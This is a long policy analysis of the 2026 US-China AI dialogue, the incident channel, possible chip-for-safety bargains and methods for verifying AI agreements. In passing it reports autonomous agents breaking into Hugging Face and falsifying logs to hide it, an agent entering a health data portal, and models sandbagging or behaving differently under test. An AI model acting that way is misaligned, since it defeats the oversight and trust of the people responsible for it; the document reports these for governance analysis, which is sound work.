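| Beijing, May | A new dialogue between the governments | Chinese purchases of 200 Boeing aircraft and $17 billion of American farm goods a year; new boards for trade and investment | Licences for about 880,000 chips of the H200 class by 11 May |
| Washington, September | The Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel | Lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way; a trade truce extended to 10 January 2027; Chinese purchases of American coal | Trump's refusal to "open up" American AI to China |
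| Shenzhen, November | An unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions, as Bessent described it | A promised action plan for the relationship | A new American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies |

### Beijing in May

After Trump's visit of 13–15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments. The ministry gave no details of the agenda, according to AI Safety in China. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", a term that covers terrorists and criminal hackers. This could have required a large concession from China, because anyone can download the open-weight models its companies publish.

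In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent said the two countries could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was ahead. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader agenda, with the two countries competing in a "race to the top" on safety.

The governments also described the rest of the summit differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Beijing also used. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, China's main diplomatic summary left out the American concerns about rare earths that the White House mentioned. New Kerala's *White House Reveals Major US-China Trade and Iran Accords, Omits Taiwan* (2026), a summary of the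 White House text, includes the aircraft and farm purchases.

The new Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods", a term that the Council on Foreign Relations thinks excludes AI, advanced chips and export controls. If so, the board could not exchange a chip licence for a safety promise, but Bessent and He, or the two presidents, still could.

Bessent expected the AI talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. Trade relations worsened in the meantime. At the end of July, someone familiar with the preparations for Xi's visit to Washington complained that new Chinese measures endangered American companies, and warned that China's "continued escalations will have consequences", according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). The trade dispute may have delayed the AI talks, but no official appears to have said so.

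### New York and Washington in September

The first talks took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short Xinhua report in China Daily, named He, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, but no AI specialists. Four days later, the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai reported that the commerce ministry had called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Beijing was therefore treating AI as part of the trade talks, at least administratively.

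Bessent spent much of those meetings on the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. By 21 September, before the presidents had met, Bessent was describing a hotline as agreed, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (Sing Tao Daily, 2026).

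After the summit, the US and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue along with the tariff cuts and coal purchases. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House wrote that the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and would set up a channel for SI incidents. China's foreign ministry announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology AI.

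Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reports, and kept using its own. The two texts match closely in substance, perhaps because they contained little to disagree about. Neither government said publicly which incidents would require a warning.

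In September the two governments agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but they accepted no limits on AI. Trump ruled out going further. As Xi's visit ended, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share US technology while the country was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

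Some Chinese officials expected more from the next round. Someone involved in the negotiations told the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested three: what counts as a serious AI risk, which incidents each government must report and how quickly, and how to include other countries. It also called for some penalty for a government that failed to report. A penalty would make the channel much more than a way for the governments to contact each other, but the article is not evidence that either government proposed one.

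### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to use the dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways in that interview: that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

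The first commitment would require a person to take part in every decision a drone made, while the second would allow a general to order an attack and leave his drones to choose their own targets. Either would go beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The declaration with Putin that day did not mention AI. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, published in Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control. He had said almost the same in July, in a speech unrelated to any agreement with Washington. His words are compatible with Bessent's account, but they do not mention armed forces or an agreement.

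Bloomberg reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI. During the same trip, he said publicly that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, a position that fits his policy better.

### The round planned for 27 November

Taiwan's United Daily News reported in November that the two sides had confirmed the promised second round of the dialogue for the 27th and were preparing it through the trade consultations. The Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as due that month when it published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) on 24 November. There appears to be no public account of a meeting on the 27th.

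The promised exchange may have taken place quietly, or the governments may have postponed it. Washington could also count the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen as the exchange. The Korea Times had assumed in September that the promise referred to that meeting, and Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue.

The silence is a little surprising because China publicised a less important meeting that week, between American and Chinese farm officials in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. China's commerce ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The farm officials reported no new agreements either, so a lack of results would not by itself explain why nobody announced the AI talks.

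By early December Washington and Beijing were quarrelling again. Sky News Arabia reported that American agencies had warned companies that China could seize their assets under new regulations if they obeyed American sanctions or export controls, and that China had accused Washington of double standards. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Were the chip licences a payment?

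If Washington gave something in exchange for the AI dialogue, it was most likely licences for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though not the company's best. By 11 May, two days before Trump's visit began, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. The figure comes from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report summarised in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

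The decision to sell came long before the summit, even though the dates look suggestive. Trump announced it in December 2025, and the Commerce Department issued the licensing rule in January. Nvidia said the reviews took more than half a year. The committee's total does not show how many approvals came in the last weeks before the summit, so officials could have timed some of them to please Beijing. But the US government had already asked for money in return for the sales, rather than safety commitments.

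It is also unclear how much Beijing wanted the chips. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders because China was trying to develop its own chips. But he had a reason to play down the sales, as Congress was criticising them, and Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips, about four times what Washington approved, which suggests that they expected strong demand. Chinese companies may have wanted the chips while their government preferred them to buy from Huawei. In that case the licences would have helped Alibaba but been worth little to Xi as a concession.

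The evidence from November is better. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bloomberg reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Bessent's department was therefore tightening the chip restrictions while he prepared for talks on AI safety. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Nvidia said that week that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

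This was a good moment for Beijing to stop cooperating on AI if it had been doing so in return for chips. According to Bessent, Xi instead agreed to the most ambitious AI commitment of the year. If Bessent's account is accurate, it is strong evidence that Beijing was not trading cooperation on AI safety for chips. But if Bessent turned a general remark by Xi into an agreement, Xi may have withheld a commitment because he got nothing in return.

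The United States might also have offered restraint on chip restrictions in return. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent said no further restrictions on the older chips were necessary and he expected no change in the H200 policy, even though Nvidia had stopped selling. Leaving the permission in place was a small concession once Nvidia had stopped using it, but it signaled to Beijing that Washington was not planning a complete ban. Washington had other reasons for restraint, though, above all its need for Chinese rare earths, and the trade truce already covered the exchange of restraint for rare earths.

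### Tariffs, purchases and Taiwan

The tariff agreement does not seem to have been exchanged for AI safety cooperation either. It covered $30 billion of goods in each direction. If one government had traded tariff cuts for safety cooperation, it would probably have opened its market to more goods than the other did. Equal totals can still hide an unequal deal, since a large cut on soybeans might matter more than a small one on toys, but no public evidence suggests that either side accepted worse tariff terms in return for AI safety cooperation. The two sides had still not carried out the cuts on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Standard's *China says agriculture group under China-US Board of Trade to meet soon*. Beijing had gone ahead with the AI talks in September without waiting for the cuts.

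China's other known commitments included promises to buy aircraft, food and at least 10 million tonnes of coal in both 2027 and 2028. The United States was receiving these orders as well as the AI talks, so the orders cannot be what it gave in exchange for the talks. China presumably expected something in return for the orders, and the truce is the obvious candidate.

Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said after Shenzhen that China had gained "strategic space", including the American position on Taiwan and an easing of the technology embargo, while the United States had gained nothing strategically. According to Xinhua, Trump told Xi that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Earlier presidents had said the same. Wang was describing a bargain across the whole relationship, and she does not claim that Trump changed his words on Taiwan to get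 an incident channel.

Some American actions in the weeks around the Beijing summit made a deal of that kind less likely. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, and that the State Department imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran. A government trying to win China's goodwill on AI would have been unlikely to accuse Chinese entities of stealing AI so close to the summit.

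It is also unclear which side would have made concessions to get the alert system. Washington proposed it, but Xi had shown interest in an emergency channel when he met Biden in 2023, and in Shenzhen he suggested one that would include Russia. When both governments want a hotline, neither can demand much in return for agreeing to one.

### Alarm at new models and escaped agents

Both governments might have agreed because they had started to fear AI. In May, the Chinese think tank CICIR cited Mythos, Anthropic's flaw-finding model, as an example of how quickly the risks were growing. Just before Trump arrived, the Communist Party's *People's Daily* called AI safety a shared challenge for China and the United States. Mythos is also relevant to Bessent's stated aim, since a terrorist could use such a model to attack a hospital or a power grid.

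In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how, after a similar accident, Beijing or Washington would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack.

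These incidents probably changed what the officials discussed. In May Bessent spoke of keeping models away from non-state actors. In September he wanted to discuss agents that escape control, and Yuyuan Tantian likewise wrote that both countries would need to know at once if a model escaped. The break-in at Hugging Face came between the two meetings.

It cannot explain the decision to hold the dialogue, which Trump and Xi had made two months earlier. Fear of AI also did not make either government hurry. Their officials took four months to hold a first conversation and left the hard questions for a second, which may not have happened. Trump may have been worried enough to want warning of an accident, but in the same week that he agreed to a channel for accidents, he was calling for AI development not to be slowed.

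The best-known incidents of the year also involved American systems. If that continued, Washington would send most of the warnings and Beijing would benefit from receiving them. Shared concern about such incidents would then give China good reason to want the channel even without a US concession. Bessent has alleged that Chinese models were used in cyberattacks, so China might end up sending more of the warnings, but judging by the public record of 2026, it had little to lose from the channel.

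### Agreements that cost little

The third explanation is that neither government asked for anything in return because neither gave up much. In May they promised to talk, and in September they promised to talk again and set up a channel. Officials could fulfil these promises by holding a few meetings and sharing a telephone number. The term "super intelligence" also fits this explanation, because Trump could announce that Xi liked it while Beijing kept writing "AI".

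Neither government's description of the September dialogue included Bessent's aim in May, to stop powerful models from spreading. This omission also supports this explanation. If Washington had pursued that aim seriously, China would have had to restrict its open-weight releases. Bessent may have raised it in private, or he may have dropped it because he expected Beijing to refuse or to ask for something large in return.

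The Shenzhen understanding is the hardest case for this explanation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. A real promise to involve a person in all military decisions would slow the PLA down, so one would expect China to have asked for something in return. But nobody wrote the promise down, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work. A general who objected could say that his system was not making a "major" decision, or that the officer who switched it on counted as the human. The understanding might matter if it leads to a written text, but in its present form China gives up almost as little by it as by the talks.

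Agreements that require few concessions can still be useful. Both presidents wanted successful summits, and a dialogue on AI gave them something to announce when they could not settle their disputes over chips or rare earths. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks Xi wanted "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If he is right, the dialogue itself was useful to Xi, because it gave the two governments another reason to stay in contact and made a new trade war a little less likely. Bessent could present it as an achievement.

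At a panel after the September summit, McGuire said its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. This is consistent with his view that China will accept limits only when it has fallen much further behind. He still thought a dialogue could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

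The Washington summit fits McGuire's prediction, but it also fits others. Trump also refused to slow American AI, because the United States was ahead. Even if Xi had offered a pact to limit development, the United States probably would not have signed it. Kyle Chan of Brookings says that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. The same confidence gives him less reason to accept limits, so a wider lead could make talks easier without making the two governments more likely to agree on significant concessions. McGuire would answer that Chinese fear could eventually change this, but the events of 2026 do not test that part of his argument.

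On present evidence, the two governments made the agreements mainly because doing so required them to give up little. Alarm probably explains why Bessent and his Chinese counterparts turned to the subject of runaway AI agents in September. Washington may have traded concessions on chips or tariffs for safety commitments, especially in private, but that would mean China accepted concessions it partly ignored or had not yet received, then made a larger promise as Washington withdrew some of them.

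### How later events could tell them apart

The round planned for 27 November could provide a first test. If Beijing cancelled it because of the new chip rule but let the farm officials meet four days earlier, China was making AI talks depend on export controls while keeping trade separate. If the round went ahead and the Americans explained how they test their models, the chip rule had not stopped China from cooperating. A postponement by Washington would mean something different.

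The end of the trade truce on 10 January 2027 would offer another test. If the truce lapses and Beijing then closes the incident channel, it will have treated the channel as part of the trade settlement. This would not prove that Beijing received a concession for the channel in September, because China also suspended the climate talks over Taiwan without ever having received anything in exchange for them. A record of what the negotiators offered each other in New York would be much better evidence, particularly a draft that made one concession depend on another.

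If the two governments are alarmed, their work at home should show it. Paul Triolo told VOA that both would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to handle the warnings. If Washington and Beijing create these without waiting for each other, they are probably worried about the incidents themselves. If the channel still has no staff after a year, the promise required little of them.

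The most direct way to find out whether Beijing wants something in return for safety commitments would be to ask for a demanding one. Gilad Abiri, in his Caixin article, wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Washington could propose that both countries require tests for biological risks and hold back any model that fails. If Beijing accepted without asking for anything, its concern about safety would look serious. If it asked for chips in return, the United States would have a specific offer to consider, which it has never publicly had. American officials might also find that they could not make the same promise for their own companies, in which case the obstacle would be on the American side.

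## Whether safety promises can be checked well enough to be traded

If Beijing agreed to test every new model for biological risks and hold back any that failed, Washington would still have to find out whether Chinese companies were complying. Under the hypothetical figures used earlier for that rule, Washington should give nothing in advance if it thinks China is more likely to cheat than to comply, but without inspections it can only guess how likely cheating is.

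Inspections also let one country deliver a concession in instalments and stop if the other cheats. Suppose Washington makes a concession worth 4 units to China, in equal parts over a year, and China gives up 3 units by following the rule. If China complies, it ends the year 1 unit ahead. If it cheats and inspectors take three months to notice, it also ends up 1 unit ahead, because it has received a quarter of the concession and given up nothing. Complying is the better choice if inspectors notice sooner, but if nobody ever notices, China gains all 4 units by cheating.

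An inspector who sees enough to be sure a country is keeping its promise may also learn something useful in a war. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is so rare. He gives the example of the 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not scientific calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

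### What New START inspectors counted

New START, which expired in February 2026, is an example of good inspection. Each government gave every missile and heavy bomber a unique number, told the other twice a year where its weapons were, and sent notices of changes in between. Each could send inspectors up to eighteen times a year, including ten visits to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile after they arrived, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. If the hosts said a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

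This was a small sample. If one missile in twenty had carried an extra warhead, ten such checks would have had about a 40 percent chance of finding one. But a government that cheated could not know which missile the inspectors would choose, and satellites could count silos and submarines between visits. The treaty's negotiators also accepted an inaccurate measure that was easy to check, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

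An AI model is much harder to count than a warhead because it is a file that its owner can copy onto a drive and move to another building. Two models of the same size look alike from outside, even if one can help design a virus and the other can't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Most proposals for checking limits on AI development start with computer chips because, like missiles, they are physical objects that few factories can make.

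### Warnings of incidents

Washington could tell that Beijing had failed to warn it of an incident only if it learned of the incident some other way. An American company might notice if a Chinese AI agent broke into its network. But Washington would probably never know if a model escaped its test environment in Hangzhou and engineers shut it down an hour later.

How much of the promise anyone can check therefore depends on which incidents it covers. The experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks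 using AI, and said both leaders should quickly learn of anything affecting nuclear command systems.

The choice of threshold matters in cases like that of the OpenAI model that entered an Australian health data portal. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have. Triolo's and Chan's examples both involve a victim who might notice and complain. Sisson's research accidents may have no victim, so they are the easiest to hide.

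Even an honest government cannot report an accident that its companies have not told it about. Triolo advises both countries to first require companies to report incidents, but the United States is far from doing so. Lee and Hedlin (2026) write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, that bills to change this have stalled in Congress, and that the White House accord signed by the leading companies sets no reporting deadlines. The main federal testing centre, CAISSI, has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no comparable specialised centre. If Beijing did not warn of an accident, Washington might not be able to tell whether Beijing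 had concealed it or had never heard of it.

The two governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Only the staffing would be easy to check, because each side could send test messages and time the replies. Operators of the 1963 hotline tested it every hour. But a working line is no use if the other side refuses to answer. Kimmel recalls that during the Chinese spy balloon crisis of 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the PLA did not connect the call.

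IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes following an alert with consultations and a review, with technical officials and company representatives working in subgroups. In a review, the warned country could compare the alert with traces the agent had left on that country's networks. It would also want to know how the agent had escaped and what else the agent could do, and the answers might reveal an unreleased model's abilities. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

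### Tests before release

The United States can already partly check a promise to test models, at least for the open-weight models that worry Washington most. Once a Chinese company publishes such a model, American evaluators can download it and run the tests themselves. If it readily helps with a biological weapon, they know the company either skipped the tests or ignored the results. That finding could justify ending American concessions, but it would come too late to stop the model from spreading.

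To check a model before release, inspectors would need access to it while it was still a commercial secret. They could watch the tests or repeat a sample of them, but the developer might show them a safer version than the one it planned to sell. To detect a swap, they could record the tested model's hash, a short code that changes if the model's file is altered, and later compare it with the hash of the model in use. That requires proof of what the company's computers are running. The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, lists this among the claims it hopes to make provable.

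A developer could also train a model to do badly on dangerous questions while inspectors were present, or the model might behave differently because it detected a test. The developer would want to keep its model secret from inspectors, and they would want to keep their questions secret so that nobody could prepare for them. The American government would have a further reason to keep the questions secret, since good questions about biological weapons can themselves be sensitive.

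*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, suggests doing such checks on small computer clusters that both sides could physically secure. Nobody has yet built one that Washington and Beijing both trust. The paper also warns that proving a model scored below some level on a test would not prove that the test measured the danger properly. A Chinese company could therefore keep its promise exactly and still release a dangerous model.

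### Human control of weapons

Inspectors could learn least about whether a country was keeping a commitment to human control of weapons. They might see at a missile base that two officers must act before a launch, but they could not see whether software elsewhere could send the same order. They could watch an operator approve every target a drone attacked during an exercise, but the drone might have a setting that let it choose targets when it lost its radio link, or engineers might add one after the inspectors left.

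To rule this out, inspectors would have to read the weapon's software and confirm that every similar weapon ran the same version. They would also learn how to jam or deceive the weapon. With nuclear forces, they would learn how orders reach the missiles, the information most useful to an enemy planning a first strike. Neither military would plausibly allow such inspections. Spies and defectors might still reveal a violation, but a government could not easily share their evidence.

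The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 has no agreed wording for inspectors to check. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a third wording from Bessent, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A written definition would help by letting officers from the two countries discuss whether a particular procedure complied. They would learn how seriously the other military took the rule, though not whether it would follow the rule in a war.

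Washington therefore has little reason to make concessions for a military pledge unless it believes the other side wants to keep it. That belief is reasonable for pledges about nuclear weapons, but much less so for pledges about drones.

### Limits on training

A limit on training would restrict development the most, but inspectors could check it better than a promise about drones, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors would have to find the chips, determine whether they were being used to train a model, and check that the training matched what the developer had declared.

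*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips, because secret data centres would be hard to find. If inspectors picked 200 chips at random from a complete list and found every one where it should be, they could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1.5 percent were missing, the share Plan A would tolerate. A complete list would be hard to get. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping to smuggle Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), and he has pleaded not guilty. A White House official has also accused the Chinese company Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand, an allegation China's government has disputed.

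Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require location tracking on exported advanced chips (Mondaq, *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, 2026). The bill would not cover chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China, so Beijing would have to supply location records for those chips itself.

Researchers have made more progress on detecting what known chips are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and power use, which do not reveal the model or its data. In 1,404 runs on real hardware, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised cases. The largest machines tested had eight chips. The method also assumes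 that the owner cannot falsify the readings, and preventing that would require tamper-resistant hardware.

A power meter outside the owner's control avoids that assumption. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for this rhythm in simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 percent of these short readings, but with a full day of readings the method still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing power for the same result.

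False alarms matter too, because each one could start a diplomatic quarrel. The five-minute test wrongly detects training 1 percent of the time, which would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. The researchers cut the rate to 0.1 percent by using a full day of readings, or about one false alarm per site every three years. However, they have not tried the method on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm.

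A meter cannot show which model a company is training or whether the training breaks a rule. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device to record hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An inspector could later demand the data behind a random sample of hashes, and a separate secure facility would check it without showing it to the inspector. If a company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 demands would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it. The design would make it hard to send the results of secret training out through the cables, but guards would still have to stop people from carrying them out on a drive. The researchers have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

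Other designs would put the check inside the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that issue receipts. A receipt could confirm, for example, that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing anything else about the model. A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), estimates that one necessary piece of software would take about four person-years to develop. That is a small expense for companies that spend billions on data centres, but fitting the devices everywhere and persuading both governments to trust them would take far more money and effort.

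Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check compliance by combining six largely separate methods, from features built into chips to interviews with staff. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they work badly if the people involved are loyal or frightened. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret government project to foreign inspectors would take an enormous risk. Baker and colleagues judge that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

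Companies already accept intrusive inspection in other industries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts a treaty limiting AI training, points out that American meat producers may slaughter animals only when a government inspector is present. But those inspectors work for the producers' own government, not a rival's. Daley adds that better AI would let inspectors detect more violations from the same records, but also infer more secrets. A power reading that seems harmless when the two sides sign an agreement might reveal much more a few years later.

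Limits on computing power would also become less effective as researchers found ways to train better models with less of it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might check limits on the research itself. It leaves open which research an agreement should forbid, which would be hard to decide because an idea for making training more efficient can look like ordinary computer science. Inspectors would also have to read the notes and messages that contain companies' most valuable secrets.

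*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep adding computing power. The longer the pause lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumed training could reach the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival would have to respond. In one illustrative case, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. That figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but by the same reasoning a pause would probably last longer if it also limited the production of new chips. A good meter might expose cheating at a known data centre within a day, but a hidden data centre could stay secret for most of the time the rival needed to respond.

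### Promises that work without inspectors

Governments have often found unverified agreements useful. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the September agreement has no means of verification or enforcement, and judges it as a confidence-building measure instead. Even without inspections, a government has its own reason to warn a rival when silence could start a war.

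China would be more tempted to break a promise it made only in exchange for concessions than one that serves its own interests. Hotlines and a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are easy to trust for this reason, but they are also the promises for which Washington has the least need to offer concessions. If China promised to stop dangerous open-weight releases, any breach would be public at once, but checking a limit on training would require inspectors.

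Self-interest can also fail to make a government communicate in a crisis. The PLA could have used the 2023 call to calm the dispute over the balloon, but it did not answer. A government may put anger or secrecy ahead of giving a warning, even when the warning would do the most good.

Daley discusses an agreement that would go beyond warnings by requiring each country to declare its largest training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Each country could still develop whatever it liked. The arrangement would expose fewer secrets than a search for forbidden research and would give both governments practice with inspections. He concedes that a country in the lead might refuse if it expected its advantage to become permanent.

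### A joint trial

In 1974 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but they disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, and the two governments ratified the treaty in 1990. Amodo, a firm that cites the experiment as an inspiration for work on AI, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The system repeats a computation to check what a company claims to have run. Amodo also reports that Lucid Computing, a startup, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes.

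These trials do not yet show whether the methods would satisfy two governments that distrust each other. American and Chinese engineers could test this with a few hundred chips in a third country. One team would secretly train a model in randomly chosen weeks and run ordinary work in the others. The other team would have to work out when training took place using only the power readings and the hashes. The teams would then swap roles. They should report how long detection took and how often the inspectors raised a false alarm. A separate group should try to extract trade secrets from the same records.

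Some Chinese scholars are already interested in verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for more testing of verification methods and for research on them that both countries can trust. The incident channel would need a simpler trial. Each government would stage harmless incidents without notice and record whether a warning arrived and whether anyone could act on it.

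If visiting engineers caught nine in ten secret training runs within a week, Washington and Beijing could reasonably decide what a training limit at declared data centres was worth in a negotiation, though they would still have to worry about undeclared ones. If the engineers could also work out from the records how a model was built, neither government would admit them to its best data centres, however good they were at detecting violations.
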